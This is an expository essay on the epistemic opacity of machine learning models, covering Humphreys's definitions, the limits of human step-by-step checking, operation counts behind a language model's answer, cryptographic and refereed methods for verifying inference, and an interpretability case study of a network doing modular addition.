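# Epistemic opacity of machine learning models and the limits of human verification of their computational steps

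## The claim that no human can check every step of a computation

A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything in it that bears on whether its result is justified. The philosopher Paul Humphreys brought the term into the philosophy of science to describe computer simulations, which scientists use to calculate step by step how a storm or a galaxy will develop. A simulation can involve too many operations for anyone to check them all. Philosophers and computer scientists now also apply the term to machine learning models, which can perform just as many operations and follow rules that no person wrote in advance.

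### Machine learning in outline

In ordinary programming a person writes the rules, whereas in machine learning a person chooses a formula with many adjustable numbers and a program sets those numbers from examples. These numbers are called the model's parameters, or weights.

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, is about the simplest case. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and returns 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 if it is not. Suppose a perceptron filters spam using two inputs, whether the message contains the word "prize" (1 or 0) and whether the sender is in the address book (1 or 0). The weights are 2 and −3, and the threshold is 1. A message containing "prize" from an unknown sender scores 2 × 1 − 3 × 0 = 2 and goes to spam. The same message from someone in the address book scores 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1 and goes to the inbox. Each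 multiplication, addition and comparison is one computational step, and anyone can check these few by hand.

A deep neural network stacks many layers of such units, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. Training is the computation that sets its weights. The training program starts from more or less arbitrary weights, runs examples through the network and measures the error, L, between the network's outputs and the right answers. It then shifts every weight w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

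w → w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as w increases, and η is a small number that scales the shift. The program repeats this very many times with further examples. Inference is the later computation in which the trained network, with its weights now fixed, turns a new input into an output.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers often use "the model" to mean the function that training produces. The paper distinguishes "prediction opacity", where a person can't follow how the trained function gets from an input to an output, from "learning opacity", where a person can't follow how training arrived at that function.

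### Humphreys's two definitions

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (online 2008, print 2009), Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of it. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

Opacity in the plain sense is common and mostly harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives the example of bookbinding, which is opaque to most readers but can be learned. Essential opacity cannot be removed by study, and because it holds for everyone of the same nature, a cleverer colleague cannot remove it either.

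Both definitions rely on the phrase "epistemically relevant element", which Humphreys deliberately left open. He wrote that which elements count depends on the kind of process. One mathematician may regard a line in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it trivial enough to omit.

The claim is that no human can examine and justify every element of the processes that produce a simulation's output. Humphreys added that "no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand" most of these computations. The impossibility is practical, not logical, since the idea of a mind that could read through a trillion multiplications involves no contradiction. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for Trust* (2018) takes the limits to be those of human action, namely finite time, finite space and finite mental capacity. It also quotes a later remark by Humphreys that humans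 can no more have unbounded memory and arbitrarily fast computational speed "in principle" than they can "in principle" see atoms.

Humphreys drew from this what he called the anthropocentric predicament. Philosophers had always treated science as something that people do and judge. He held that many fields now have nonhuman epistemic authorities superior to people, who have to work out how to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. He dated the change to the 1940s, when physicists first ran Monte Carlo methods (calculations that use random sampling) on electronic computers.

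The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that about thirty years ago Humphreys saw a likeness between early neural networks and Monte Carlo simulations. Some of those simulations were also inscrutable in practice, but physicists used them anyway. Humphreys's last papers discuss the opacity of deep networks directly and call it "representational opacity". As Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, people build the hardware and choose the architecture, but the computer constructs the internal representations, which people may be unable to translate into the concepts of any science. Ratti thinks Humphreys is too gloomy about the consequences. On Ratti's account, scientists control a tool to the degree that its workings meet their field's standards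 and someone can trace, by those standards, how it reached its result. Ratti argues that Humphreys looked mainly at the learned representations and so missed other parts of a machine-learning system over which scientists keep a good deal of control.

### Is any of this new?

Humphreys wrote the 2009 paper in reply to Frigg and Reiss, who had argued in *The Philosophy of Simulation* that simulations raise "few if any new philosophical problems". They reasoned that doubts about a simulation's result come down to two questions. The first is whether the model's equations describe the real system, which people have always asked about models. The second is whether the computer's numbers are close enough to the true solution of those equations, which can be very hard to settle but is a mathematical question.

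Frigg and Reiss used the example of a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. When the hinge is locked, the equation of motion has a solution that a student can write down, but when the hinge is free, the equation can only be solved numerically. The symbols stand for the same angle, momentum and position in both cases. Frigg and Reiss wrote that if a mathematician found a formula for the hinged pendulum, nobody would have to rethink how the equation relates to the world.

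Humphreys replied that a formula would change something important, because a person could then follow the route from the model to the prediction, and the opacity would be gone. He argued that Frigg and Reiss had considered what the symbols mean but ignored how anyone gets from the symbols to a result. He also rejected their hypothetical computer that works out every state "in no time at all" as a philosophical fantasy, since a weather model that takes a million years to run can't be used to predict the weather.

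Frigg and Reiss did concede one new difficulty. When a model that people can solve by hand disagrees with the data, the fault lies in the modelling assumptions, barring an algebra mistake, but when a computational model disagrees, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the algorithm, or both. Even if the computational model agrees with the data, two errors may have cancelled out. The philosopher Eric Winsberg took this point further. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, scientists sometimes choose their equations to cancel errors that the numerical method introduces, and then it is unclear what checking the equations separately would mean.

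One advantage of a trained network over a simulation is that its weights determine the function it computes, apart from rounding, so there is a definite answer to whether the machine computed that function. But a network may lack the theoretical support that some simulations have. The equations of a climate model are based on established physics, which gives some reason to trust them. People often use machine learning where they do not know the causal relations at all, and in those cases no theory supports the function that training found.

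### One step and all the steps

Two statements about checking sound alike:

- For each step, there is someone who could check it.
- There is someone who could check every step.

In a large computation, a person can check any given step but not every step, just as a reader can open any book in a national library but has no prospect of reading them all. Evidence that any single step can be checked therefore does not support the claim that a person could check them all.

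A person checking one multiplication per second without sleep would need about 32 years to check a billion. A thousand people working at the same rate could finish in under twelve days. Humphreys's claim about groups therefore holds only for computations above a certain size, which depends on how many people are available and for how long. Even after the thousand people had finished, none of them would know all the steps, because each would have checked only a thousandth of them and would rely on the others for the rest. A person working alone would have to rely on notes made decades earlier. If that person made one mistake in every ten thousand multiplications, the full check would contain 100,000 mistakes.

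Humphreys mentioned speed alongside complexity as a source of opacity. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed has little to do with it, since even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, and a programmer can read the code and the logs afterwards. Humphreys had suggested in a 2004 book that a computation slowed to human pace would in principle become transparent. Creel answers that a person might not live long enough to see the slow version finish. Her objection to speed as a source of opacity seems right for anyone who wants to audit a result at leisure. But speed matters to anyone who must act on the result now, which is why Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines the steps as opaque if the responsible person cannot survey them in time for the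 decision.

Checking every step of one run also leaves the rest of the program unchecked. Programs contain branches, and each combination of branches is a separate path from input to output. The philosophers John Symons and Jack Horner, whose argument is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, estimate that typical scientific software has more than 10⁸ paths and consider it hopeless to test them all.

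Someone could check every step of a computation and still not understand its result. Creel notes that, given an image and all the weights of a modest network, a patient person could follow every unit's response and arrive at the network's classification. That person would have confirmed the arithmetic but might still have no idea why the network classified the image as a dog, or how much any one unit contributed. Beisbart (2026) similarly concludes in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* that Humphreys's opacity applies to some forms of machine learning but is only one cause of researchers' complaints. Another is that they lack informative descriptions of their models at any level above the individual operations. Which elements count as "epistemically relevant", a vague phrase in Humphreys's definition, depends on the question. Every multiplication is relevant to whether the machine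 multiplied correctly, but perhaps no single multiplication is relevant to why it classified the image as a dog.

### The sceptical argument

Suppose that nobody can survey the steps. It may seem to follow that nobody should believe the output. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The computation that produced output O has more steps than any person or group can survey.
2. A person is justified in believing O only if that person, or someone on whom that person relies, has surveyed every step of the computation.
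3. Therefore no one is justified in believing O.

The reasoning is valid. Premise 1 is Humphreys's claim, and for large enough computations few people dispute it. The conclusion therefore depends on premise 2, the survey premise, which usually goes unstated. Durán and Formanek state it explicitly and reject it, though they describe it as an assumption behind essential opacity itself. That description is a little unfair to Humphreys, because his definitions concern what a person knows about a process, not what it takes to be justified in believing the result. In the same passage he calls it a long-standing issue whether the user of a scientific instrument needs to know what goes on between input and output. He was also not sceptical about simulation. In the 2004 book, as Creel reports, he was ready to stop insisting on transparency where opacity could not be removed, and to improve models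 by trial and error instead.

The survey premise excludes far too much knowledge, although it is true that one bad step can spoil a result and that someone who skips a step cannot rule out by inspection that it was the bad one. Durán and Formanek begin with mathematicians, who make claims about infinitely many numbers without checking each one. For example, every composite number is a product of primes. A composite number splits into two smaller factors. Each factor is either prime or splits again, and the splitting must stop because the factors keep shrinking. This short argument covers every composite number without anyone checking them individually.

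Some outputs can also be checked directly, without following the steps that produced them. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, one multiplication is enough to check it, whether the program found the factors by a clever method, a faulty method or luck. And as the example of the thousand checkers relying on their colleagues' word showed, a large survey depends on testimony and memory. Someone who accepts such a survey already accepts grounds for belief other than having looked at every step.

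So a weaker premise should replace the survey premise: a person is justified in believing O only if that person has some good ground for it, whether a survey or something else. In symbols, with J for "someone is justified in believing O", S for "someone has surveyed the steps" and G for "someone has another good ground", the premise is J → (S or G). Together with not-S, this implies J → G, so if anyone is justified, it is on some ground other than a survey. The sceptical conclusion, not-J, follows only if we also assume not-G, which amounts to assuming that a survey is the only source of justification.

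This defeats the general argument but does not justify belief in any particular output, which still requires G. For G, Durán and Formanek propose computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable algorithm justifies belief in its output whether or not anyone can see how it works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others have proposed that people may rely on simulations much as they rely on their senses or on other people's word, by default and without first collecting evidence. Symons and Ramón Alvarado reply that a machine is not trustworthy merely because its makers or the mathematics it uses are. The soundness of mathematics is not enough to make people trust a mathematician's calculations, since they also want to know whether that mathematician is competent.

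The same disagreement appeared in the comments on Schliesser's essay on language models. Kenny Easwaran remarked that relying on such a model is about as opaque as relying on a human expert. Another reader replied that people have long been familiar with human experts, who also go through training periods and something like peer review. The two cases are alike, but the likeness supports relying on a model only where someone has built a comparable record for it.

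### Kinds of opacity

People complain of opacity for different reasons, some of which have nothing to do with the number of steps. Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 paper, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, separates three sources: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and complexity of the system. An email provider's spam filter illustrates all three. The provider may keep the filter's workings secret so that spammers cannot read them, and disclosure would end this kind of opacity. If the provider does publish the code, a customer who cannot program still won't understand it, though a programming course or a hired expert would help. An engineer with the code, every weight and years of experience may still be unable to say why one message went to spam, because of the system's scale and complexity. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* identifies this third kind of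 opacity as a variant of Humphreys's.

Creel takes up the engineer's problem and divides it by what the engineer might want to know.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm that a program carries out. Climate models often lack it, even though people wrote every line of their code. Over the years, programmers join sub-models for clouds, oceans and ice, and where these do not fit together they add "kludges", local patches that make the model run but have no basis in theory. The resulting program may no longer follow the algorithm its programmers intended.

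*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. When cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, computed the same quantity with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, they found coding errors that the field had not known about, including inaccurate numerical integration. They knew what the software was supposed to calculate, but the mistakes were in how the code calculated it.

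*Run transparency* is knowledge of how a program ran on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of high-altitude balloon telescopes and corrupt the measurements. Reading only the algorithm and the code would not reveal this error.

Creel holds that a person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. This contradicts Humphreys's hope that breaking a process into acceptable steps would also reveal the algorithm. Neural networks support Creel's view. An engineer can know the training algorithm perfectly and read every weight and connection in the trained network without knowing what procedure the network has learned for telling dogs from cats.

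### What people check in place of the steps

When people cannot check every step of a computation, what they check instead depends on what they need to know. Someone checking a large language model's answer may only need to know whether the computer carried out the stated computation. Researchers who take a small network apart want to know how it calculates. With Claude, Anthropic's language model, they can also compare how it reaches an answer with how it says it does. Engineers check whether a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions meets a written requirement for every input it could receive. A separate program could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, however the proof was found. Doctors who use an unexplained model to read mammograms need to know whether it helps patients, and astronomers who make images of black holes need to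 know whether an image supports a conclusion about the black hole itself. A customer refused a phone contract by an automated system needs an explanation good enough to contest the refusal.

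## How many steps lie behind one answer from a language model, and whether they can be checked

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It repeats nearly the same arithmetic with the same weights for every token, so counting the steps for one token is enough to estimate the number behind a whole answer.

### One token's route through the model

Suppose someone has asked for the capital of Australia, and the model has so far written "The capital is". A program has split the text into tokens and replaced each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The latest token, "is", now goes through these operations:

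1. The program looks up the list of several thousand numbers that training has assigned to "is". This list is the token's embedding.
2. In the attention block, it multiplies the list by three matrices (rectangular tables) of weights to produce three new lists, the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query with the key of every token so far, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives each token a score. The softmax formula, exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become 0.88 and 0.12.
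3. It averages the tokens' values using these fractions, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the list from step 1. This is how information from "Australia" can reach "is".
4. In the feed-forward block, it multiplies the list by a matrix that makes it longer, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, multiplies by another matrix that restores the original length, and adds the result to the list again.
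5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 in every further layer, with different weights in each.
6. A last matrix turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks the highest-scoring token or draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely.

Before each block, the program also rescales the list to keep its entries within a manageable range. It then adds the new token, perhaps "Canberra", to the text and repeats the procedure. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) uses Qwen2.5-32B, whose weights anyone can download. The model has 64 layers and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens.

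### Counting the operations

Nearly all of this arithmetic consists of multiplying by matrices. Each weight multiplies one incoming number, and the program adds the product to a running total, so a token costs about two operations per parameter. A model that uses 70 billion parameters therefore needs

2 × 7 × 10¹⁰ = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

In a model that performs 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, a 500-token answer takes 7 × 10¹³ operations. A person doing one operation per second without sleep would need about 4,400 years to work through a single token. Eight billion people working at that rate could finish the whole answer in about two and a half hours if they divided the operations equally.

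A large enough group could in theory work through the steps behind one short answer, but the estimate of two and a half hours is optimistic. Most people need about a minute to multiply two numbers of several digits, which would raise the time to six days. They could work in parallel only if a machine had first recorded every intermediate result, because otherwise the people assigned to layer 40 would have to wait for layer 39. The count also leaves out the tokens of the question and the attention scores, whose number grows with the square of the text's length. In Solberg's system, attention makes up about half of the computation at 16,384 tokens.

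Training the model takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to run the model, two to work out how the error depends on each layer's inputs, and two to work out how it depends on the weights. If the model trains on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the same eight billion people about 25 million years.

Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model released in April 2026, has 284 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion per token, according to Vultr's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*. Each layer has 256 alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one, and a small scoring step selects six of them for each token. Using 13 billion parameters requires about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, which would take one person a little over 800 years at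 one operation per second. Eight billion people could check a 500-token answer in 27 minutes, but they would also have to check that the model had selected the right experts.

### What the check would leave unexplained

Suppose the eight billion people finish and find no mistake. Like Creel's patient person with the dog picture, they would have confirmed the arithmetic but still could not explain why the weights give "Canberra" a higher score than "Sydney". Pooling their notes would not help, because the notes contain only calculations.

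This fits Beisbart's view that Humphreys's opacity is only one cause of researchers' complaints, such as the difficulty of predicting what a model will do. Another cause is the lack of higher-level descriptions. Beisbart compares the complaints to symptoms and Humphreys's opacity to a proposed diagnosis.

The imagined survey supports Beisbart, since it removes the uncertainty about the steps but the complaint remains. The comparison between the two models above also supports Beisbart. An answer from DeepSeek V4 Flash takes about a fifth as many operations as one from the 70-billion-parameter model, but that doesn't imply that it is five times easier to understand.

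A higher-level description might be that a certain group of units looks up the capital of the country named in the text. Someone who knew this could predict what would happen if the question were about Austria, but could not practically do so from a list of multiplications. Researchers have found such descriptions for some small networks, but none that covers a whole large language model.

Beisbart leaves open whether "opacity" should be an umbrella term for all these difficulties or the name of one of them. The narrower use seems better because the difficulties have different remedies. For example, a machine can check arithmetic much faster than people can, but checking the arithmetic does not produce a description of the computation.

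Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, puts more weight on size. Søgaard takes a model that everyone finds transparent, adds one property of deep networks, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. People can easily follow a decision tree with three if-else rules but not one with a million nested rules, so size is sufficient to make predictions opaque. Non-linearity is not sufficient, since even small decision trees are non-linear and people follow them without trouble. This is compatible with Beisbart's view, because size can be sufficient for opacity without being its only cause, and a network small enough to survey may still lack a useful description.

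### Why training stays opaque with full access

Søgaard argues that size alone does not make *training* opaque. A Naive Bayes classifier classifies film reviews using counts of how often each word appears in positive and negative ones. If "superb" appears in 30 of 1,000 positive reviews, its weight for positive reviews is 0.03. Even if the classifier has a million such weights, anyone can check one by recounting, whereas no comparable count can check a weight in a deep network.

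The philosopher Florian Boge, whom Søgaard quotes, draws a related distinction between how a network learns and what it has learned. How-opacity concerns how training changes the network's function in response to data, while what-opacity concerns the content of the result. Boge holds that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity. That seems right, since an engineer who found the units that look up capitals would know something about what the network had learned but might have no idea how training had produced it. Boge also holds that only deep networks have what-opacity. Søgaard answers that people also fail to explain the predictions of other large models, so if Boge is right, what-opacity must be narrower than that failure.

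The people who train a model have the algorithm, the data, the code and the starting weights, and they can record every update. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, by Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl, argues that this access is complete but still not enough to make training transparent to them. Unlike a meteorologist, who can never measure today's air exactly, an engineer has an exact description of the training process, but still cannot anticipate, even roughly, how a given choice will turn out without running the training.

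A rule from population biology, x → 4x(1 − x), is a small example of how this can happen. Ten rounds give about 0.530 when x starts at 0.51, but about 0.996 when it starts at 0.52. Anyone with a calculator can check all ten rounds, but the only practical way to learn the outcome is to calculate every round.

For neural networks, Stein and Raidl cite experiments on the method for drawing the starting weights. In one, changing one of the method's settings determined whether the network learned at all. In another, the choice of method changed the test error by up to 12%. This evidence is weaker than the population example suggests, because a new method changes all the starting weights at once. Stein and Raidl concede that the argument depends on what counts as a small change.

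Training also contains a feedback loop. The size of each weight's update depends on all the current weights, and every update changes them. Researchers have therefore struggled to find a workable theory of how the weights of a realistic network develop. They study training by experiment instead, and run into common experimental problems such as set-ups that favour the hoped-for result, loosely defined concepts, and statistical tests whose assumptions do not hold. Some published findings have failed to replicate.

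The training data add to the difficulty. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment in which changing a single training image, too slightly for anyone to see, reversed the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The experimenters had looked for a harmful change, so the result is evidence that such a small change can have this effect, but not that it usually does.

Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, since a network that did not respond to its data would not learn. Their argument better supports the claim that people cannot predict the course of training than the claim that they cannot work out afterwards what a trained network does. It gives no reason to think that a machine cannot check whether training ran as described.

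### Running the computation again

The simplest machine check is to run the model again and compare the results. The checker needs the weights, the same input and enough hardware, and has to assume that two correct runs give the same results, although they often do not.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, even when every step follows the rules. For example, a machine that keeps three digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition. But it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it adds 0.8 to 100 and rounds 100.8 up.

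The order in which a language model adds numbers can depend on other users' requests. A server processes requests from several users together as a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the program splits up long sums. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that changing server load is the main reason identical requests get different answers. A difference in the last digit usually has no effect, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can determine which one is chosen, and every later token then follows a different text. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) credits Thinking Machines with a test in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs.

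A mismatch is therefore poor evidence of cheating unless someone has first fixed the order of the operations. Thinking Machines rewrote the routines that add long sums so that batch size no longer affects the result. Different makes of processor can also add in different orders. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes this source of disagreement with a library that imposes one order on all of them. The library slows large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, and running or training a one-billion-parameter Llama model by around 60%.

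Another option is to tolerate small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider supplies compact fingerprints of the model's internal values. A checker who has the model runs it again and tests whether the new values are close enough to the fingerprints. This works with ordinary arithmetic, but the checker learns only that the provider probably ran something very close to the stated computation.

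### Settling a dispute over one operation

A client may use a provider because it can't afford to run a large model itself, in which case it can't check the answer by running the model again. Arun and colleagues therefore adapt an older method, refereed delegation, to machine learning. The client gives the same job to two providers. If their answers agree, the client accepts. If they disagree, the client or someone else acts as referee and finds out who is wrong without repeating the job.

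Both providers started from the same input and weights but ended with different results, so their records must first differ at some operation. To find it, the referee asks for hashes, which are short codes computed from all the numbers in a computation at a given point. In a run of eight operations, for example, the hashes might match after the fourth, so the referee looks at the second half. They differ after the sixth but match after the fifth, so only the sixth operation is in dispute. The referee carries out that operation to see which provider got it wrong.

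Each comparison halves the part of the computation in dispute. For the 500-token answer, 46 halvings are enough, because 2⁴⁶ is about 7 × 10¹³. One person could then settle the dispute by doing a single multiplication by hand.

The referee only needs to be able to check any given step, because the disagreement between the providers identifies which one to check. This ability is little help to someone who has to survey all the steps.

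Verde narrows a dispute to one operator, such as a matrix multiplication, rather than to a single multiplication of two numbers. If the dispute is about training, the referee compares fewer than 100 checkpoints at a time until only one training step remains, and then looks for the first operator on which the providers differ. Recomputing that operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The providers must repeat parts of the training to produce more closely spaced checkpoints, but with 20 checkpoints at each level this adds less than 6% of the original run. Paying two providers at least doubles the cost, and Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times that of an ordinary run.

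The method depends on exact reproducibility, on hashes that nobody can forge, and above all on at least one provider being honest. If both providers return the same false answer, the referee has no disagreement to examine. If they are dishonest but return different answers, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's answer. A company that keeps its weights secret cannot easily use the method, since a second provider would need a copy of them.

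### Proofs of a whole run

A single provider can also submit to spot checks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals those along a sampled path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, and the client checks the revealed values in about 12 milliseconds. This would quickly expose a provider that had swapped in another model, because nearly every path would be wrong. A small change is much harder to detect. If one path in a thousand is wrong, the probability that 100 random checks all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

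A cryptographic proof can catch even one wrong operation without repeating the run. A matrix product shows how this is possible. Suppose a provider multiplies

A = (1 2; 3 4) and B = (5 6; 7 8)

and reports C = (19 22; 43 51), where a semicolon separates the rows. The last entry should be 50. Instead of redoing the product, the client picks two numbers at random, say r = (2, 3), and works out A(Br) and Cr, which must be equal if C = AB. Here Br = (28, 38), so A(Br) = (104, 236), but Cr = (104, 239). The client has caught the error without finding out where it is.

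The check saves almost no work for matrices this small. For two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes 5,000³, or 125 billion, multiplications, while the check takes 3 × 5,000², or 75 million. A wrong C passes only if the random numbers cancel the error. If the client draws each number from about two billion possibilities and does the arithmetic modulo a prime of that size, the chance of this is at most about one in two billion. Solberg's system uses a related technique, the sumcheck protocol, which lets the client test such claims without handling the matrices. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights, and the proof ties the answer to that fingerprint. Solberg calculates an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³, under the standard idealisation that the hash function behaves like a random one.

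In a zero-knowledge proof, the client learns only that the statement is true and nothing else about the weights. Solberg's proofs do not have this property, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so they suit an auditor of an open-weight model. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic published in November 2026, hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

Proof systems of this kind need exact whole numbers, so Sable and FlashProve replace the original model with an integer version in which every rounding has one right answer. They also calculate modulo a prime, so a dishonest provider might substitute one number for another that counts as equal, such as 150 for 49 modulo 101. Solberg prevents this by proving limits on the size of the numbers in every relation.

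The integer version is a slightly different model. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Test scores differed less, with integer versions of two Qwen3 models scoring within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, for FlashProve, none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the integer model's top choice at every token. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the integer version to customers, and any published test scores would have to come from it too.

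In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as the run itself. The newest systems take 40 to 100 times as much. The table compares them with zkGPT, an earlier system for much smaller models. *zkComposer* (2026) reports the zkGPT measurements, which were made on a 192-core machine. The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

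| System and source | Model | Tokens proved per second | Cost relative to running the model | Size of one proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, in *zkComposer* | GPT-2 size | 0.4 | about 1,560 times | – | – |
| Sable, in Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 41 to 50 times | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| FlashProve, in Help Net Security | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (17 billion used per token) | 110 | 72 to 94 times | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 21 seconds on one processor thread |

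The relative overheads are only roughly comparable, because each system has its own baseline. Solberg estimates that a proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, while FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

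Proofs also differ in what they cover. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the point where it stops and any random draws, which follow from a seed that the provider did not choose. FlashProve handles texts of up to 1,024 tokens and does not check random draws, and its main benchmark checks only one generated token per request. Checking every token took no measurable extra time, but a reply that the provider cut short would still pass. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is designed to avoid the integer version by proving that each operation of an ordinary run, including random draws, stayed within permitted rounding limits. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and part of the argument that the system hides the weights is unresolved.

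Proofs can also cover training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each update and combine the results into a single certificate for the whole run. Other systems prove less but need less computation. For instance, they may prove that the finished model reaches a stated score on examples that an auditor picks. The computation needed for that proof does not grow with the number of training steps, but the proof does not show how the model reached the score.

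### Checking the checker

A person still cannot check such a proof by hand. For 4,096 tokens, Solberg's verifier must compute 4.2 million hashes. Even at one hash per second, this would take a person seven weeks, and each hash involves hundreds of elementary operations. The user still relies on a program, but one that does far less computation and that anyone can run.

This makes it important that the program is correct. Anthropic and its collaborators wrote two verifiers for FlashProve, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They proved in Lean that the slow verifier accepts only statements that their security theorem covers. The fast one has no such guarantee, but it has agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Help Net Security notes that the paper, the Lean version and the working code may still differ, and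 that someone has to read the Lean statements to see whether they express the intended claim. A person can do that reading, although nobody could go through 10¹³ operations.

The user also relies on the commitment. Anyone can recompute Solberg's fingerprint for an open-weight model from the published weights. If the model is closed, matching fingerprints show that the same weights produced two replies, but the user needs another source to learn which model those weights belong to.

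### Correct execution and true answers

Suppose the model had wrongly answered "Sydney". A second run would have given "Sydney" again, two honest providers would have agreed on it, and a zero-knowledge proof would have passed. These methods test whether the stated weights turn the stated input into the stated output, so they don't detect mistakes that training left in the weights.

A proof that a model was run correctly can still support belief in its answer, but only alongside separate evidence that the model is accurate. Suppose testers compare a model's answers with an atlas and find that it gets 98% of questions about capitals right. A customer who receives the answer "Canberra" can apply that figure only if the same model produced the answer, and the provider might have switched to a cheaper one. The proof rules out such a switch, provided that it covers the version the testers examined.

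## A small network whose method of calculation was worked out in full

Modular addition is like counting hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, because the hours start again after twelve. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to do such sums and then worked out from its weights how it did them.

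The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 units in its feed-forward block, and about 225,000 parameters. It receives two numbers and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. A person doing one operation per second without sleep could follow its calculation of one sum in about a week, and a computer can run all 12,769 possible pairs almost instantly. It was therefore easy to check whether the network adds correctly, but nobody had a higher-level description of how it adds, the kind of description that Beisbart finds missing for most models.

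Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs. It soon got these right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised its examples. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

### Addition by rotation

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. The number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers go round the circle once, and with k = 14 they go round it 14 times. Either way, adding 113 to a number brings it back to the same point, as addition modulo 113 requires.

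The network works with the cosines and sines of these angles:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and feed-forward blocks combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, in line with two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The last matrices give each candidate answer c the score

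   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only when c is the right answer.

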